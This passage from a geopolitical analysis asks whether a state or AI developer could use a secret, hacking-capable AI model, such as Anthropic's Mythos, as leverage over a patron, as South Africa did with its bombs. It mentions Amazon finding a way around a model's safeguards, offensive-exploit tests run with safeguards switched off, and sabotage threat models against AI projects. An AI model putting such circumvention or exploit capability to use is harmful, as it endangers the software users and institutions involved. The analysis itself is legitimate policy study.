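| No cheaper way to prevent that step | Doubtful, since American and French warnings were enough in 1977 | Depends on what the patron controls |

The most plausible candidate today is skill at breaking into computers. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

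### Proof that uses up the threat

A client could hide such a model, or only a list of the flaws the model had found. It is hard to prove that the list is real without making it less useful, because a patron that sees a flaw can have it repaired. South Africa, by contrast, could have shown a bomb to an American official without losing it.

Anthropic's partial solution for flaws that nobody had yet fixed was to publish a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the computation and check that the result matches. A match proves that the company had written the document by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real. A client could reveal three flaws out of a hundred and publish hashes of the rest.

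Letting the patron test the model is better proof. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with American intelligence agencies, in which Mythos found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner claimed that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the report's unnamed official cautioned that finding a flaw in hours is different from exploiting it in hours. Even the official's account is strong evidence, because the government saw the model find flaws in its own systems.

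However, each test also shows the patron what to repair. Anthropic gave its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could make such repairs. A patron might ask to borrow the client's model for a few months to fix its own software, which could be much cheaper than defending the client.

Fixing the flaws takes time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the most capable AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In a crisis lasting days, the patron could not fix enough of them to ignore the threat.

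### A middle power and its supplier

Most countries have little of this kind to hide. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer (a company that makes the most capable general models). Such a country could still use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) so that anyone with enough chips can run it. But a patron would not worry much about a threat to release something close to what is already public. The client would need to add something valuable of its own, such as a large store of software flaws it had found with the model.

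In writing about AI and middle powers, "strategic ambiguity" already refers to governments keeping others guessing about whose side they will take, whereas South Africa kept others guessing about what weapons it had. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies three countries caught between the United States and China. South Korea delays choosing a side. Singapore works with each power on separate subjects and offers audits and certificates that both can trust. India promotes its own ideas about what AI rules should be for, as it did when it hosted the G20 summit in 2023. Tran does not assume that any of the three planned its strategy.

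South Korea has some leverage over Washington through its chip factories, which are not secret. Tran cites a projection that the country would make about 19 per cent of the world's semiconductors by 2025, including over 60 per cent of memory chips, and argues that harsh American controls could push it towards China. This leverage is insecure because Samsung and SK Hynix needed American waivers to keep supplying US equipment to their plants in China, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke those waivers.

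Dependence like this gives a patron several easy ways to punish a client. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists restrictions on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, design software and cloud computing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the leading models.

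The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

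This also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to reverse the decision. A ban on chip shipments to a single country would do less damage at home. It could not physically stop a client from releasing a model next week, because the client would already have the chips it needed, but it would threaten years of future supplies, much as the United States used reactor fuel to press South Africa.

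Repeated cut-offs would eventually weaken this threat. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by building or reviving their own systems, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Stumpf complained of a similar effect from American penalties on South Africa.

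Independence in AI is harder to achieve, because the cost of the leading models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. For now, most middle powers fail the last requirement, since their patron could punish them more easily than rescue them. A client of China would have a similar problem, because Beijing could withhold the next generation of models, even though it could not recall weights that Chinese companies had already published.

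### A developer and its own government

An AI company has a better claim to need protection. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. The study says that states threaten AI companies in ways no single company can handle. Some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services and would gain if governments acted on it, but the point about states is hard to dispute.

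In April 2026 Anthropic had a possible patron, a danger of this kind, and a capability that the government could check. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that before launching the model, Mythos, the company briefed senior officials on what it could do in attack and defence, including officials at the agencies that protect infrastructure and test AI models. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate Mythos. This account comes from the company, and the columnist discloses that his fiancé works there.

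About two weeks before the launch, an error in Anthropic's website software exposed a draft announcement of the model. The public learned of it before the company was ready, as the world had learned of the Kalahari test site. AI Central's newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that in the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies and discussed what to do if AI came to favour attackers.

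Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the company's position in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* as an obligation to inform: "the government has to know about this stuff". No public account describes Anthropic asking for protection in return, or threatening to release Mythos if officials refused. Much of what the company and officials discussed remains private, so Anthropic may have asked for something quietly, but the available evidence points to private disclosure without a bargain for protection.

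In June the government was the one making demands. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the export restrictions on Fable 5 followed a warning from Amazon, which had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. It still had to satisfy the Commerce Department before the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland quote a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

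The White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so without being ordered to. It objected that this should not become "the long-term default", but again there is no sign that it asked for protection.

Telling the government about a dangerous model may soon be too routine to work as a threat. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. If most developers take part, a company that discloses a dangerous model will only be following the usual procedure.

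There is some evidence that Mythos gave Anthropic leverage. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration kept defending this label in court while trying to give more federal agencies access to Mythos. But this is the ordinary bargaining power of a company with a good product, since it came from officials wanting to use the model rather than from fear of what Anthropic would do if they refused.

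A threat to release the model would also have been hard to believe. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Publishing a model it had called dangerous could have cost it much of that value. Unlike South Africa by the late 1980s, a developer still has nearly everything to lose. It could also carry out the threat only once, because it could not threaten to publish weights that were already public, whereas South Africa could have tested one bomb and still had five.

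### How long the threat would last

A secret AI capability gives less leverage as competitors catch up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects 2 units of harm for every month earlier that criminals get such a model, and that helping the client would do 5 units of harm to its own interests. If competitors are six months behind, a release would do 12 units of harm, so helping is worthwhile if it reliably prevents the release. If they are only two months behind, the harm falls to 4 and the government should refuse. South Africa did not have this problem, since a nuclear test would probably have been as unwelcome in Washington in 1988 as in 1980.

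The length of the lead is uncertain. Clark said in April that other companies would have similar systems "in a few months", and that Chinese open-weight models would match them in a year to a year and a half (Fortune, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models might need only about six months to catch up at finding bugs.

A test in July suggests that the lead is longer for turning flaws into working attacks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and British and American government institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole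 attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and the browser result comes from a single benchmark. Still, the test suggests that a client with a leading model might have had a usable threat for more than a few months.

### Attack before help arrives

Telling anyone about the capability could also endanger the client. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival states would sabotage any country's aggressive attempt to dominate others through AI. The methods range from secret cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme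 in the early 1960s.

Their argument is about great powers seeking dominance, so a small country with an AI model that is good at hacking might not provoke an attack. But a client has a reason to exaggerate its capability, and a claim alarming enough to make its patron act could also alarm its enemy. The client would tell only the patron at first, but the patron might pass the news on. In 1977 Washington and Moscow worked together against the South African test.

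Timing matters more for an AI client than it did for South Africa. Training a leading model takes large data centres, and a strike before training is finished could destroy the project. Afterwards the client can hide copies of the weights elsewhere, though it still needs chips to run the model at scale. An AI client that began bargaining with a half-finished project, as South Africa perhaps could have, would reveal the project when an attack could do the most damage.

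Attackers can reach data centres. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. American ownership did not protect the buildings. However, nothing suggests that Iran was attacking a hidden AI capability, so the strikes show that a rival could attack one but are little evidence of when it would.

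*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state close to building very powerful AI could avoid provoking such an attack through diplomacy, limits built into models and hardware, and internal rules on who may use the systems. A client using the South African method would have to reassure its enemy in these ways while frightening its patron, and either message could undermine the other.

### The best case for the parallel, and against it

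The parallel works best for an ally under invasion that already has a capable model, runs it on its own chips and keeps copies in several places. The ally could tell its patron that it is about to attack the invader's networks through flaws in widely used commercial software. The patron's hospitals and banks run the same software and cannot repair it in time. The invader could learn the flaws from the attack and use them elsewhere. To prevent the attack, the patron might send weapons or press the invader to stop the invasion.

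This threat would be more believable than South Africa's because the ally would have a military reason to launch the cyberattack even if nobody came to help, whereas a nuclear test would not have stopped Cuban tanks. If the patron already leaned towards helping, the warning could be enough to persuade it.

A developer might not need to threaten anything. Once officials know a company holds a dangerous model, they have their own reason to stop a foreign state from stealing it. Their concern resembles the fear of who might inherit South Africa's bombs. But the company wants to prevent the theft as much as the government does, so its position is closer to an ordinary request for protection than to a catalytic posture.

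The main argument against the parallel is that the parties that most need a patron are unlikely to have the capability. South Africa made its bombs from its own uranium. A middle power today would probably need foreign chips to build a leading model, and its patron can control the suppliers those chips depend on. The developers that have such models are mostly in the United States and China, whose governments can order them to stop. A country that could build one without outside help might be strong enough not to need a patron.
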